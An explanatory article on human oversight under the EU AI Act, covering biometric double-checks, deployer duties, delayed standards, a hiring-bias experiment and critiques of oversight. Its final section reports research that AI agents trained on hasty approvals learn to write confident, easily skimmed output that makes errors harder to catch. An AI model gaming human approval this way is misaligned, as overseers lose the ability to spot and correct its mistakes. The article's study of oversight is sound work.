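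The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organisation using the system can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The reason, according to the Act's explanatory recital (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is that a wrong match has serious consequences. The recital allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator.

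How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people judge "separately". Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will confirm a false match 1 time in 25. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, it will still happen 1 time in 5. Independent review also rejects more true matches. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, the pair will reject 19%.

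The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

### What the employer has to do

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For hiring software, this is typically the employer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have to:

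- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them

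This division makes sense because the provider controls the screen and the employer controls who uses it, but good oversight depends on both. A provider might design a careful review screen for a recruiter who handles 20 applications a day, and an employer might then assign 300, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The employer's duty to give "necessary support" arguably includes enough time, but the article doesn't say how much and leaves employers free to organise their own staff.

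The 2026 amendments also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems is separate.

### The new dates and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that date with these:

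| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as "older" if it was on the market or in use before the relevant date in the first two rows. The exemption also covers later copies of the same design, so a company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling that design for years without meeting Article 14. Few companies may rely on this for long, because they usually want to update their software, but the exemption gives them a reason to avoid large changes.

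The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into a specification that engineers can follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that disagrees has to prove that the system breaks the law. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

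In October 2025, the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the delayed standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The standard on human oversight will probably miss that target. The German standards institute DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, which leaves little time for revisions and approval. The standard on quality management is further along. Its formal vote closed in June, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as not harmonised. In the meantime, companies can use guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

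The draft on oversight is more detailed than the law. The contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) include separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, on overloaded overseers, on keeping biometric reviewers independent of each other, and on testing for automation bias. If the clause on testing stays in the final version, it could matter more than anything in Article 14, which mentions only awareness of the bias.

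### A screen for a recruiter

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, give an example of a hiring screen. They carried out the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Plus signs count in an applicant's favour:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
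|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male + + | Female − − |
| Age | 18–34 + | 35–54 = |
| Nationality | German + | Italian − |
| Education | Middle = | Low = |
| Income | High + + | High + + |
| Interview | Low − | Low − |
| Overall grade | + | − |

The system recommends A. Both applicants have the same marks for education, income and interview, so A's advantage comes entirely from being male, German and younger. A recruiter who notices this has a good reason to disregard the recommendation.

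It is much harder to tell from this screen which applicant to hire. To overrule the system with reason, the recruiter would also need to see:

- **What the grade predicts, and how often it is right.** "Good performance after one year" and "likely to accept an offer" are different things.
- **The evidence behind each mark.** The recruiter can check a quotation from the interview, but can only accept or reject the word "Low".
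- **Missing information.** The software might not have recognised a foreign qualification, for example.
- **The ranking without gender and nationality.** In this example, only the difference in age would remain.
- **Results for whole groups.** The screen could show what share of men and women the system recommended among the last 500 applicants.
- **The people it rejected.** A recruiter who sees only a shortlist can't rescue anyone who isn't on it.

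The recruiter would also need an override button that is as easy to use as the accept button, with a space to record why they overruled the system.

The group results matter because bias is often invisible in a single case. Suppose the provider removes gender but keeps income, and women in the data earn less than men for the same work. The system would continue to favour men, but every individual screen would look neutral, however carefully someone read it.

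### The experiment with hiring and lending professionals

Gaudeul and colleagues tested whether people using a screen like this one correct a biased system. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones left them out.

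Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with a fair system and some with a generic one. The researchers warned the people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they favoured men and Germans. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, so the warning apparently had little effect.

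However, they didn't follow either system very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had ignored the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. People overrode the systems partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides didn't necessarily correct errors. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

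The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but its support for the second depends on what human oversight is compared with. Women did worse when professionals used the generic system than when they chose alone. But the system strongly favoured men and people followed it only weakly, so it would probably have discriminated more if it had made the decisions itself. The experiment didn't test the system without human oversight.

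The professionals also had a financial reason not to correct the bias. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one on the researchers' data (91% versus 85%). The researchers didn't test the models on a separate group of applicants, so both figures may be too high. Still, most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the system, whether it was fair or generic.

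Real recruiters may be in a similar position. In follow-up interviews and workshops about how they would decide, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An employer could provide some of this guidance fairly easily, for example by telling recruiters to disregard any ranking that depends on gender. Buying a system that doesn't use gender would be even simpler. In the experiment, changing the model removed the gender bias from people's choices, but warning them about the model did not.

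### What counts as effective oversight

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but it doesn't define the word. On a narrow reading, a system complies if it has the right functions and instructions, which fits the article's list of things that people must be "enabled" to do. On a broader reading, a system with all those functions still fails if trained users almost always accept its wrong answers. This fits the article's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Courts haven't had to choose between the two readings because the duty doesn't apply yet.

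Legal scholars have drawn attention to the word "aware" in the passage on automation bias. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, but neither article requires anyone to resist it. It is hard to see how the law could, since people usually don't notice when they are relying on a machine too much, and a recruiter who accepts a bad recommendation may have considered it and honestly agreed. If recruiters faced penalties for accepting wrong recommendations, their safest course would be to reject the system's advice whenever they were in doubt, even when it was right.

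An authority could look for patterns across many decisions instead, but this is harder than an ordinary product inspection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but testing whether recruiters notice bad rankings means planting some and counting how many they catch. The authority then has to decide how many is enough, because the Act doesn't set a threshold.

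Green (2022) makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. After reviewing 41 policies, Green argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official may then take the blame for an error they had little chance of catching. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

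The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports Green's claim about what people can do, but it doesn't directly support the claim about legitimacy. That claim is plausible because the law treats decisions more favorably when a person is involved. For example, the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer who wants to avoid that rule has a reason to add a human reviewer, whether or not the reviewer can catch errors.

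This objection applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that requires only a human reviewer, because the Act also sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management. A provider can't lawfully skip those requirements just because a recruiter will look at the results. Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain after a provider has met them. But Green wants evidence that the oversight works before an employer starts using a system, and the Act doesn't require it.

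The law can change what companies build, even if it can't make people resist automation bias. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) argue in *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development* that the 2021 draft of the Act turns oversight, testing and documentation into compulsory design work, and so gives specialists in human-computer interaction a larger role in developing AI. They also expect the draft to make it harder for companies to avoid regulation by adopting ethical principles without tackling the harms.

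This reply is partly convincing. A provider that has to keep records of its tests would find it awkward to sell an interface on which recruiters missed four out of five planted errors. But if the final standard lets providers satisfy the clause on automation bias with a training slide and a signature, most will do only that.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Article 14 treats a person's ability to oversee an AI system as something that good design can support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and argue that using AI agents gradually destroys this ability.

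They describe a loop in which an agent produces more material than its user can follow, so the user starts to skim and approve it. The user gets less practice at the underlying work, loses skill, and no longer has a clear picture of what the agent is doing. Developers may then treat the quick approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them. The agent learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

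Some parts of this loop have stronger evidence than others. Habitual approval is well documented, and Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make errors harder to catch. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. The Polish colonoscopy study's results have other plausible explanations, and some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is individual users' online complaints. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating in a real product, and the paper describes it as a potential loop.

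Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that no interface can fix a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. They respond to the suggestion that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on tired users' preferences could make matters worse.

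They propose about 20 supports, some for developers and some for employers. Experiments have tested several of them, or something close:

| Proposed support | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, but didn't eliminate it |
| Have software check actions first | Anthropic's check stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did |
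| Review related actions together | Checks partway through an agent's task saved time |
| Train people to evaluate AI critically | Doctors with such training still followed wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group |
| Plant errors to see whether reviewers are alert | Common in research, but not tested as a trigger for breaks or retraining |
| Practise the task without AI | Ten minutes of manual monitoring helped in an older study of automation |
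| Reward careful review | Larger bonuses for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments |
| Breaks, rotation and shorter shifts | Indirect, from studies of how quickly attention fades |
| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Track whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | New proposal, untested |

Most of these tests lasted a single session, but the paper is about effects on people over months. An employer could study those effects by having some recruiters rank every tenth batch of applications without AI, then testing all recruiters on the same planted errors after six months. The result would also help the employer judge whether its overseers still had the competence that Article 26 requires.

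Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can stop working once people have a reason to improve their score. If an employer rewards long review times, for example, a recruiter can leave an application open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game because the recruiter has to find them.
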